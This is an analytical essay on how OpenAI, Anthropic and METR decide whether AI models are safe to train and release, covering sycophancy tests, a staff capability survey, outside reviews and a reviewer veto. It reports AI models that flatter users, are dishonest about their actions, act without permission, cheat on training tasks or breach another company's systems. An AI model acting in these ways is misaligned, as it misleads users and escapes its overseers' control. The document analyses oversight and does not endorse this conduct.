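In the first row there are about seven false alarms for every real one, so cancelling an update over a complaint makes sense only if a bad launch does at least seven times as much harm as a needless cancellation. In the second row the ratio is 2.4. Good A/B results should hardly change these figures, since a flattering update pleases users too.

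Deciding between the two readings would require OpenAI's record of past vibe checks: what the testers wrote before each launch, how many objected and how strongly, whether the company went ahead, and what problems appeared in the following weeks. Updates that nobody complained about matter as much as the others, because they show what the testers miss. No such record is public, and it would be short, because OpenAI had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year. Any version the company held back would also have no outcome to compare.

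The testers' record is harder to judge because the version OpenAI restored, GG from late March, was also too flattering, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had been sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. If testers had objected to GG too, they were right and overruled both times. If they had been happy with it, they missed a milder case of the same fault, and their approval is less reliable than the April episode suggests.

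A company that launches despite a vague complaint can fairly argue that the problem is clear only in hindsight. That defence is weaker here, because OpenAI could have delayed the launch for a week while the testers collected the conversations that bothered them. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it would have lost little by waiting, and if the Slack channel existed, the testers already knew what to look for. Pausing over every complaint would be more disruptive, delaying about a third of all updates at the higher false-alarm rate in the table.

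### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch and to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block it. It said it would block a launch based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals even when A/B tests looked good, a rule that would have stopped the April update. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let interested users opt in to an early trial, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

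OpenAI quickly kept its promise about sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for its slower reasoning version, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the main model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o with free users and 75% less often with paying ones. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the training and test scores share a definition, both could miss a subtler kind of flattery, much as measures of users' approval missed flattery in April. The A/B figures are some reassurance, because this time OpenAI measured sycophancy itself in live conversations instead of whether users were pleased.

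An average can still hide large differences between topics. Willison's *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”* quotes a 2026 analysis in which Anthropic used an automatic classifier on conversations where people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. The classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% about spirituality.

OpenAI was slower to address a closely related risk, emotional reliance, which is an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. OpenAI had said in its May post-mortem that research on this risk was not yet part of the launch process, and that was still true when GPT-5 came out three months later. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the model of 15 August with an update of 3 October on tests that did not exist when the August model launched. A higher score means fewer answers that break OpenAI's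 policies.

| Test | August model, scored afterwards | October model |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health (signs of delusion, psychosis or mania) | 0.273 | 0.926 |

OpenAI built these tests from cases that its models were handling badly, so the August model's 73% failure rate does not apply to troubled users in general. But reviewers in August could not have seen the gap because, like the reviewers in April, they lacked the measurement that would have shown it. By then, the company had written down that this measurement was missing. In October, OpenAI added both subjects to the standard safety tests for future models.

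OpenAI has also tried a check that depends less on predicting the next fault. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, it took recent conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. This can show how often a behaviour would occur in ordinary use before any user encounters it, though someone still has to choose which behaviours to label.

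There is good evidence that behaviour can now block a release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that a model must pass before staff may use it internally. OpenAI introduced these because of the model's hacking ability and an earlier security incident, not because of flattery. In September 2026 the company cancelled the model's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reported that the new model was not always honest about what it had done and went ahead without users' permission.

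It is much less certain that testers' impressions alone can stop a launch. The reported faults of GPT-6.1 Astra were specific, so its cancellation does not show what happens when the scores are good and a few people are uneasy. No public case settles this, but that is only weak evidence of a broken promise, since a company that quietly drops an update has little reason to announce it. OpenAI has not published how many testers must object, or how strongly, to stop a launch. Such a rule would be hard to write because reviewers can disagree. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether answers to distressed users were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

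Commercial pressure on the reviewers has not eased. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Two months later Altman declared a "code red". Drawing on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, Tangermann writes in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted the company to make better use of "user signals" and to lead a public ranking in which people vote for the answer they prefer.

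## Anthropic's survey of 16 staff on Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's review of it

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, it gave good measurements more weight than the impressions of a few testers. In February 2026, as Anthropic prepared to release Claude Opus 4.6, its automated tests could no longer determine how capable the model was, so the company relied mainly on the impressions of 16 employees.

The employees judged whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, once engineers had improved its tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model plan and carry out long tasks). The question came from Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which at the time set a threshold at the ability to fully automate such a researcher's work. A model with this ability might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods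 of assessing risk could not keep up. Anthropic also treats skill at AI research as an early warning of dangerous research skills in other fields.

Specialist teams wrote a report on the model's abilities, and another internal team criticised it. The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, rather than the 16 employees surveyed, then made the decision.

### Why staff opinion became the main evidence

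Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, its published account of its tests before release, reports that the company had used short AI research tasks to rule out that a model could do a researcher's job. A model that fails these tasks cannot do the job, but passing them is much weaker evidence that a model can, because the job also involves week-long projects, vague instructions and competing priorities.

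Opus 4.6 passed most of the tasks. One task was to make a piece of code run faster, and Anthropic considered a 300-fold speedup equivalent to 40 hours of expert work. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup, more than twice its result with the standard scaffold. A better scaffold could evidently make the model much more capable, which made it harder to forecast the next three months.

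Anthropic therefore asked people who were using the model. Its earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users, but this one also included staff from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Anthropic explained that heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate, while people with little experience of a model cannot judge it well. Both points are fair, but a simple count of answers cannot address both, because it gives equal weight to someone who has tested the model's limits and someone who has barely tried it.

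The company did not decide in advance how many positive answers would mean the model had crossed the threshold. It only expected a model at that level to get "many affirmative responses" across most or all of its research areas, so it is unclear whether five out of 16 counts as many.

### From five dissenters to none

| | Unlikely within three months | Likely within three months | Already possible | No direct answer |
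|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 11 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Anthropic's summary after follow-up | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| METR's corrected count | 15 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Several of the five who did not answer "unlikely" had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with that view. Some thought the model could not handle week-long tasks even with human help, or said that it had sped up their own work very little. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then summarised the survey as showing that 0 of 16 participants believed the model could become a replacement within three months. It repeated this claim in its February 2026 Risk Report, a broader argument about the dangers of its models.

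METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed the part of the Risk Report that relied on the survey. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) says, based on correspondence with Anthropic, that one of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". That may well be true, but it doesn't mean the person's answer to the survey question was no. METR instead reported that one participant gave no direct answer and the other fifteen put the chance below 50%.

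One missing answer hardly changes a count of 16, but the error is instructive because a yes became an unclear answer, which then became a no. Janis listed mistaking silence for unanimity among the symptoms of groupthink, but this error could have happened without any desire to agree, just from someone summarizing five conversations in one line.

The Risk Report's summary also left out the word "modest", which the questionnaire had used to describe the improvements to the scaffolding. A respondent who thought modest improvements would not be enough might have expected ambitious ones to succeed. Anthropic acknowledged in the system card that some respondents believed Opus 4.6 could already do the job with sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

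### What happens when only the dissenters get a second question

Checking only the surprising answers on one side distorts the count, even though checking surprising answers is good practice. Suppose a follow-up conversation has a one-in-five chance of changing a person's answer, whatever it was. If Anthropic talks only to the five, on average one of them switches to "unlikely", and the expected number of "unlikely" answers rises from 11 to 12. If it talks to all 16, on average one of the five still switches to "unlikely", but 2.2 of the eleven switch away from it, and the expected number falls to 9.8.

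Suppose each conversation has a chance q of changing someone's answer. The expected number of "unlikely" answers is then 11 + 5q if Anthropic talks only to the five, and 11(1 − q) + 5q if it talks to everyone.

| Chance that a conversation changes an answer | Expected "unlikely" count, five questioned | Expected "unlikely" count, all 16 questioned |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.5 | 10.4 |
| 20% | 12 | 9.8 |
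| 50% | 13.5 | 8 |

Selective follow-up can only raise the number of people who agree. It raises that number more when people are less certain of their answers, so agreement looks strongest when the answers are least reliable.

At least four of the five changed their answers. If each had a one-in-five chance of changing, the probability of this would be about 0.7%, so random wavering is a poor explanation. Anthropic says the five had misunderstood the question, which fits their inconsistent answers. But if four or five people misread the question in one direction, it may have confused some of the other eleven too. They might have imagined a job more demanding than an entry-level one, or judged the model with its current tools rather than the tools available three months later. Anthropic doesn't describe any follow-up with the eleven.

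The five may also have sensed which answer the company hoped for. METR pointed out that employees may feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than in a questionnaire. It had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed these five hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

A fairer rule would have been to question anyone whose answers conflicted, in either direction. Respondents estimated that Opus 4.6 had raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%. If the person who reported 700%, or eight times their previous output, had also called replacement unlikely, they should have been questioned too. There might have been a good explanation, such as work made up of many small tasks that the model does quickly but cannot organise.

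### METR's objections

METR graded each objection by how much it threatened the Risk Report's conclusion, and called none of them critical.

| Objection | METR's grade |
|---|---|
| The lowest available answer covered every probability from 0 to 50% | Significant |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant |
| AI could speed up research dramatically without fully automating it | Significant |
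| Anthropic did not argue why AI research should be the first field at risk | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied higher risk | Minor |
| The title and wording of the survey suggested an expected answer | Minor |
| Only 16 people took part | Minor |
| The Risk Report left out the word "modest" | Minor |

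The most damaging problem was probably that the answer options were too coarse. People who put the chance of replacement at 1% and at 45% would both have ticked "unlikely". Taken literally, the first 16 answers imply an average probability of somewhere between 16% and 66%. The lower figure assumes that all eleven "unlikely" answers meant 0% and the other five meant 50%, and the higher figure assumes 50% and 100%. After the follow-up, the fifteen remaining answers are consistent with any average from 0 to just under 50%, so even an accurate report of the survey could not have shown that the chance was very low.

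A catastrophe would require several steps beyond replacing a researcher, so the risk of one could be tiny even if the chance of replacement were 40%. But Anthropic didn't base its argument on those steps. It concluded that the risk was very low because the model lacked the ability to replace a researcher, so it needed good evidence about that ability.

METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage. Either change would take almost no effort and would let readers see whether the answers cluster near 0% or just below 50%.

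The objection about partial automation is an example of shared framing. Every respondent could correctly say that Opus 4.6 would not replace an entry-level researcher, even while the model was speeding up everyone's work. METR gave the example of AI systems that run all the experiments, write all the code and analyse all the results, while people choose the direction of the research. Progress could then become dangerously fast even though nobody had been replaced outright. The median respondent in the survey reported a productivity gain of 100%, which hinted at this kind of acceleration. Doubling each person's output would not necessarily double the pace of progress, because research is also limited by computing power and the time experiments take. But the productivity figure was still more relevant to the danger Anthropic had described than the headline result of 0 of 16.

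The reported gains may be wrong too. METR's doubts about self-assessment come from its own randomised trials. In one published in July 2025, experienced software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial suggests that the Anthropic employees' answers could be far off without their noticing, though not that they were too dismissive of the model, since the developers' mistake was to overrate AI. METR was especially sceptical when people who had not used a model much forecast what it could do with the best possible tools.

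Anthropic called the questionnaire "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", after the safety level that a positive result would help trigger. In the opening line, Anthropic told staff that their answers were one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought the wording could nudge staff towards answers that understate the model's capabilities, though it did not object to telling them the survey's purpose.

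METR's low grade for the number of participants is reasonable, because 16 is a small sample. If one in ten of all technical staff believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them 19% of the time. But the wording affected everyone who took part, so asking 160 people the same question would have made the result more precise without reducing the bias. The participants also shared an employer and a questionnaire, so by the formula for correlated errors, their answers count as fewer than 16 independent opinions.

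### Why the verdict may still have been right

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the Risk Report alone. It based its agreement largely on its own tests of the model and the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any dangerous field of science. Anthropic also sent METR extra material, including examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which METR considered meaningful evidence of lower risk.

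Months of public use provide good evidence, but a committee that meets before launch does not have it. METR's agreement in May therefore does not show that the evidence available in February was good enough.

Anthropic's openness also counts in its favour. In the system card, it published the split of 11, 3 and 2 as well as the final zero, and disclosed that it had gone back to the five, so readers could compare the first answers with the summary. It also called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it very likely that models in the near future could cross the threshold.

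A mistaken "no" would also have made little practical difference at the time. Crossing the threshold would have required a security standard that Anthropic already applied and a written argument that it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing harmful goals of its own. Because the verdict was uncertain, Anthropic wrote that argument anyway and published it on 10 February as a Sabotage Risk Report. This was a better response to the uncertainty than five more conversations, because it meant the safeguard didn't depend on a doubtful survey.

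Anthropic may not have needed the follow-up. If the sign of a model at the threshold was "many" positive answers across most research areas, Anthropic could have reported five positive answers out of 16, explained why it doubted some of them, and still concluded that Opus 4.6 fell short. That report would have looked less reassuring but been easier to defend.

### How the outside review worked

METR's review officially began on 6 March 2026, when Anthropic gave a small METR team a non-public document with more of the evidence. It contained an internal review of the Risk Report, some results from monitoring the pace of the company's research, the survey questions and details of the follow-up. The team could discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. From an earlier review, METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages that Anthropic had removed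 from the public version of an earlier report.

The team sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April. On 27 April it delivered two versions of the review, one of the Risk Report as it stood and one that assumed Anthropic would make certain corrections. The second drops the objections about the missing answer and the word "modest". METR (2026) published both on 8 May and recommended reading the original.

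Without this access, the public could not have discovered the survey's title, the wording of its key table or the missing answer. But the review came too late to affect the release. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, since 24 February, before METR started its review. METR noted that its conclusions did not apply to that model.

In return for access, METR signed a mutual confidentiality agreement. Anthropic could redact sensitive information from the review, though METR could disclose that it had done so, and Anthropic could also veto publication. It redacted nothing. METR was free to tell people that the review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if it had never appeared. A reviewer could still soften criticism in advance to avoid a veto. There is little sign that METR did, since it wrote plainly that the Risk Report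 did not adequately support its conclusion, but the public sees only the reviews that a company allows. METR said that in future it wanted companies to be able to redact its reviews but not veto them.

The arrangement grew out of a 2025 pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues presented the pilot as practice for possible future obligations in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published two reviews alongside the report, one by its own Alignment Stress-Testing team and one by METR. According to Anthropic (2025), both groups could read the passages missing from the public version, and the company asked both whether it was right to remove those passages. METR drew on both the complete and the redacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

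Two reviews with different weaknesses can compensate for each other. Internal reviewers know the company's systems and can tell when an answer leaves something out, but they work for the company they are criticising. METR's staff do not work for Anthropic, but they had to take many of its claims on trust, and METR warned that its method would not withstand a developer who tried to game it. The later review of the Opus 4.6 survey gave readers less of this cross-checking. The internal review was among the non-public papers METR received, and METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to keep the other evidence out of the Risk Report.

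METR's reviews of Anthropic's next Risk Report, dated August 2026, varied greatly in depth. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called their work "relatively lightweight" in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic again had the right to redact or veto the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. A separate team spent months studying the pace of AI research at Anthropic and saw far more material. It published its findings on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

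| Review in 2026 | What METR saw | What Anthropic removed | METR's view of the risk | METR's main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May, automated research | Risk Report, survey questions, other internal documents | Nothing | Very low | The report's evidence was inadequate |
| October, misalignment | Internal version of the Risk Report only | Nothing | Low, as a best guess | The report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
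| November, automated research | Internal version and extensive private data | Most of the evidence that METR found most informative | Low | The models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold |

In all three cases, METR accepted the conclusion about risk but had serious doubts about part of the reasoning. In October, it agreed mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards. Limited abilities provide less reassurance as models get stronger.

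The November row also shows that deeper access came with limits on what METR could publish. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the supporting evidence from the assessment, saying that the evidence could help rival developers. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of that evidence, much of which, METR wrote, had several plausible interpretations.

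Some of METR's other work gives companies less control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers several developers, none of which had the right to approve publication. METR called this a meaningful improvement, but added that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members help to choose the company's board, also had the authority to request an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

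### Later models, and the end of the count

In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a similar survey of 18 staff on Mythos Preview. *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the result. One participant thought the model was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one with three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that clarifying the question would lower these numbers, but published them unchanged. This was an improvement on reporting a zero, although the cut-off was still 50% and the sample was only slightly larger.

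At most five of 18 participants, or 28%, therefore thought replacement was at least 50% likely. For Opus 4.6, the figure from the first answers was five of 16, or 31%. Yet Anthropic described Mythos Preview's benchmark scores as a striking leap over those of Opus 4.6, and considered its hacking abilities too dangerous for general release. The samples are too small and the questions too different for a close comparison, but a survey whose results barely change after such a leap would probably give little warning of a threshold. The automated tests had failed similarly, because they could no longer distinguish between the models that mattered.

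By then Anthropic had also changed the threshold to whether AI had compressed two years of progress into one. This addresses METR's point that research can speed up dramatically without full automation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model did not meet the new threshold. Progress had run ahead of the previous trend, but Anthropic attributed the gains to causes other than AI doing research.

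Anthropic published no count of staff opinions for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model considers two ways of crossing the threshold: models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI could dramatically accelerate progress. On replacement, the most important evidence was that staff had used Opus 5 extensively in their daily work and it did not seem close to replacing them, "especially relatively senior ones". On acceleration, Anthropic used an index combining many benchmarks, and internal measures of productivity, use and output. It found that AI was speeding up its work but had not produced a sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

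This is broader evidence than 16 questionnaires, and the approach is similar to METR's advice to track other signs of progress. But impressions from daily use are harder to check in one respect. METR could find faults in the Opus 4.6 survey because it had a stated question, a participant count and a split of answers. With an impression from daily use, readers can't tell how many people shared it, whether anyone disagreed, or what happened to the disagreement. Anthropic also publishes only some of its internal measures, for competitive reasons. And because the question is no longer about an entry-level researcher, nobody can track staff opinion from one model to the next.

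In its November review, METR found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

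Anthropic has since moved closer to this view. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes a stock market filing in which the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the removed evidence, thinks Anthropic has already met it.

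## OpenAI's rule that any senior reviewer can stop a training run

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed having several senior people review the safety argument for each training run and letting any one of them stop the run. This would be a large change for OpenAI, whose safety reviewers below board level can otherwise only advise. At Anthropic, by contrast, 16 employees gave their opinions on Opus 4.6 and two executives made the decision.

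### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out three levels of review for releases. The Safety Advisory Group reads reports on a model's abilities and safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. The chief executive, or a person they designate, then makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review that decision and demand reports, and the board can reverse it.

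The advisory group depends heavily on the company leaders it advises. They appoint its members and its chair, and the chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so one person can settle a disagreement among the members. Leaders can also decide without the group, and it cannot "filibuster", or delay a decision by withholding its advice. The group does make the final decision on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework.

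In May 2026 OpenAI still referred readers of its Frontier Governance Framework to these rules. By August it was rewriting them, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI has also reorganised the staff who supply the evidence. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* that no single team now has the whole picture. OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the team, and says the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. According to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a July 2026 blog post, the safety teams come under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer. This might bring safety staff into decisions earlier, but it also means they answer to an executive whose main job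 is to produce better models.

### Reviewing the training as well as the release

The 2025 framework focuses on releases. It requires safeguards during development only for models at its highest level of ability, "Critical", and OpenAI expected to update the framework before it had such a model. In August 2026, while OpenAI was still rewriting it, Axios reported that the company had found its upcoming system Astra may have reached that level in cybersecurity. A committee that meets before launch cannot prevent harm from a model still in testing, and another unreleased OpenAI model had already breached Hugging Face's systems.

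OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, called for safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an organised argument, able to withstand challenge, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Other safety-critical industries already use safety cases. OpenAI described them as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power. For now, its reviewers will probably judge documentation that falls short of a safety case.

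According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the argument must show how the training team keeps the model from learning bad behaviour, for example by repairing training tasks that a model could pass by cheating. It must also show that the model cannot escape its test environment and that monitoring will catch known kinds of misbehaviour. Another staff member then writes a dissent report on any flaws in the argument, with a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team must respond. Finally, the argument goes to senior reviewers, who each have a veto. They include the head of research or a research vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

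The dissent report may prove as valuable as the veto, because finding fault is usually awkward but much less so for someone assigned to do it. The training run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert by the deadline, so this safeguard does not depend on anyone objecting.

The reviewers' independence is less clear. The senior research leaders in charge of a run are accountable for its safety argument, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews. But one of the reviewers is also a research leader. If that person is in charge of the run under review, using their veto would mean stopping their own project.

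It is also unclear how the veto fits with the chief executive's power to make all final decisions. Even a chief executive who could not override a veto might influence who holds one, and a company that dislikes delays has a reason to choose people who seldom object. A cautious adviser without a veto could then be more useful than a lenient reviewer with one. In late September the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that OpenAI was still implementing the recommendations and expected to adjust them.

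### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On the day OpenAI published the guidelines, news broke that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Jain said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. IT之家 said OpenAI had paused training, while other reports said it had halted the release.

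Outside experts welcomed the decision but could not judge it in detail. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford noted that OpenAI had not publicly explained what it meant by staying within scope and authorisation. He also wanted independent oversight, so that such decisions would not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to hold back a model that had failed its safety standard, but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

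The GPT-6.1 Astra case is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release when its own tests go badly. It provides little evidence about the veto and should not be counted as the veto's first success, because the guidelines concern training runs and the public reports do not establish who made the decision or whether anyone disagreed.

After a negative verdict, the company must also decide what to fix. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not remove the cause, and wanted evidence that any improvement extends beyond those tests. Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. If OpenAI trained it to pass the tests that GPT-6.1 failed, passing them is weaker evidence than it would be for a model without that training. The same month, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements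 were slowing releases.

### Veto or majority

Suppose three reviewers judge training runs independently, and each objects to 70% of unsafe runs and mistakenly to 10% of safe ones. Nobody has measured the accuracy of OpenAI's reviewers, so these figures are invented to illustrate how much the decision rule matters.

| What it takes to stop a run | Unsafe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
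| One reviewer, working alone, objects | 70% | 10% |
| Any one of three objects (veto) | 97% | 27% |
| At least two of three object (majority) | 78% | 3% |
| All three object | 34% | 0.1% |

Suppose three reviewers judge independently, and each has a 70% chance of objecting to an unsafe run and a 10% chance of objecting to a safe one. If any reviewer can veto a run, the chance of stopping it is 1 − 0.3³, or 97%, when it is unsafe and 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, when it is safe. Under majority rule, the chance is 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³, or 78%, for an unsafe run and 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 3%, for a safe one.

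Which rule is better depends on how common unsafe runs are and how much harm they do. If five runs in every 100 are unsafe, the veto stops about one more of them than majority rule does, but it also stops 23 more safe runs. The veto is then worth having if an unsafe run does more than about 24 times as much harm as a needless stop. If only one run in 100 is unsafe, that threshold rises to about 127 times.

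Those ratios are high, but a needless stop may delay the run by only a few days if the training team can answer the objection. A model that breaks into another company's systems can do irreversible damage. The veto therefore seems sensible for runs where such an outcome is plausible, but a poor choice for routine runs.

False alarms could still undermine the veto. In the example with five unsafe runs, the veto stops about 31 runs in every 100, and 26 of those are safe. Executives who see that five out of six stops were unnecessary will probably press the reviewers to object less often.

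### When the reviewers miss the same danger

The veto works so well in the table because one reviewer often notices what the other two missed. This happens less often when their errors are correlated. Suppose that something all three share, such as having read a safety argument with a gap in it, leads them to the same judgment in a certain share of runs, and that they judge the remaining runs independently. The correlation between any two reviewers' judgments then equals that share of runs.

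| Correlation | Veto: unsafe runs stopped | Veto: safe runs stopped | Majority: unsafe runs stopped | Majority: safe runs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 27% | 78% | 3% |
| 0.3 | 89% | 22% | 76% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 81% | 17% | 73% | 7% |
| 1 | 70% | 10% | 70% | 10% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the veto misses 11% of unsafe runs instead of 2.7%. Majority rule's miss rate rises much less because it relies less on a single reviewer spotting the problem. If the correlation is 1, the choice of rule makes no difference.

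OpenAI's senior reviewers work for the same company and read the same safety argument, so they are likely to make some of the same mistakes. The dissent report should reduce this overlap if it prompts them to think of different objections, but if they all rely on it to find the faults, it becomes another source of shared mistakes.

### Waiting for someone else to object

A veto can also weaken each reviewer's motive to use it. Suppose a reviewer notices a danger and thinks each of the other two has a 70% chance of objecting. Under a veto, this reviewer's objection changes the outcome only if neither of the others objects, which has a probability of 0.3², or 9%. Under majority rule, it changes the outcome if exactly one of them objects, which has a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

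Objecting usually has personal downsides, such as annoying colleagues or being blamed for a delay. A reviewer who weighed only these downsides against the harm from the run would object under a veto if the harm mattered to them at least 11 times as much, compared with 2.4 times under majority rule. If all three reviewers reason this way, they may all stay silent about a danger that each has seen. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. More reviewers make it worse, because with five, the chance that the other four all stay silent is below 1%.

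People don't always calculate like this, and a chief scientist may object simply because it is part of the job. Even if reviewers do hold back, the veto stops more unsafe runs than majority rule. If each reviewer speaks up about only half of the dangers they notice, the veto stops 73% of unsafe runs and majority rule stops 28%. But a single reviewer who always speaks up would stop almost as many as the veto does.

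### Whether it is safe to object

Senior reviewers can act only on dangers they know about, and most of their information comes from staff with much less power. OpenAI's framework gives any employee a channel for reporting possible violations and lets employees ask for a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendations. These rights are useful only if employees believe they can use them without risking their jobs.

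On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company said they had broken policies on sensitive information, and denied that safety concerns or speaking out were the reason. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

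Korbak, Balesni and Wang each gave an explanation in their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies. According to the letter, OpenAI was still developing the relevant policies while Korbak was working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said board members and senior executives knew about this. Wang said that she had access to an executive's email for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to remove it, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes. All three denied leaking information to the press.

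The main question is how clear the rules were. A company that gives outsiders access to unreleased models needs to enforce confidentiality, including among employees who work on safety. If OpenAI had clearly told the three employees what they could share, their dismissal is weak evidence that the company punishes dissent. If it was still writing the rules, as the letter describes, other employees have good reason to wonder which conversations could get them fired. Outsiders cannot tell which was the case without seeing the investigation's findings.

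Even a justified dismissal can frighten the people who remain. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. It is unknown whether they would put their names to a public position now. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Doing so would help whichever account of the dismissals is right, and it would take the company little effort.

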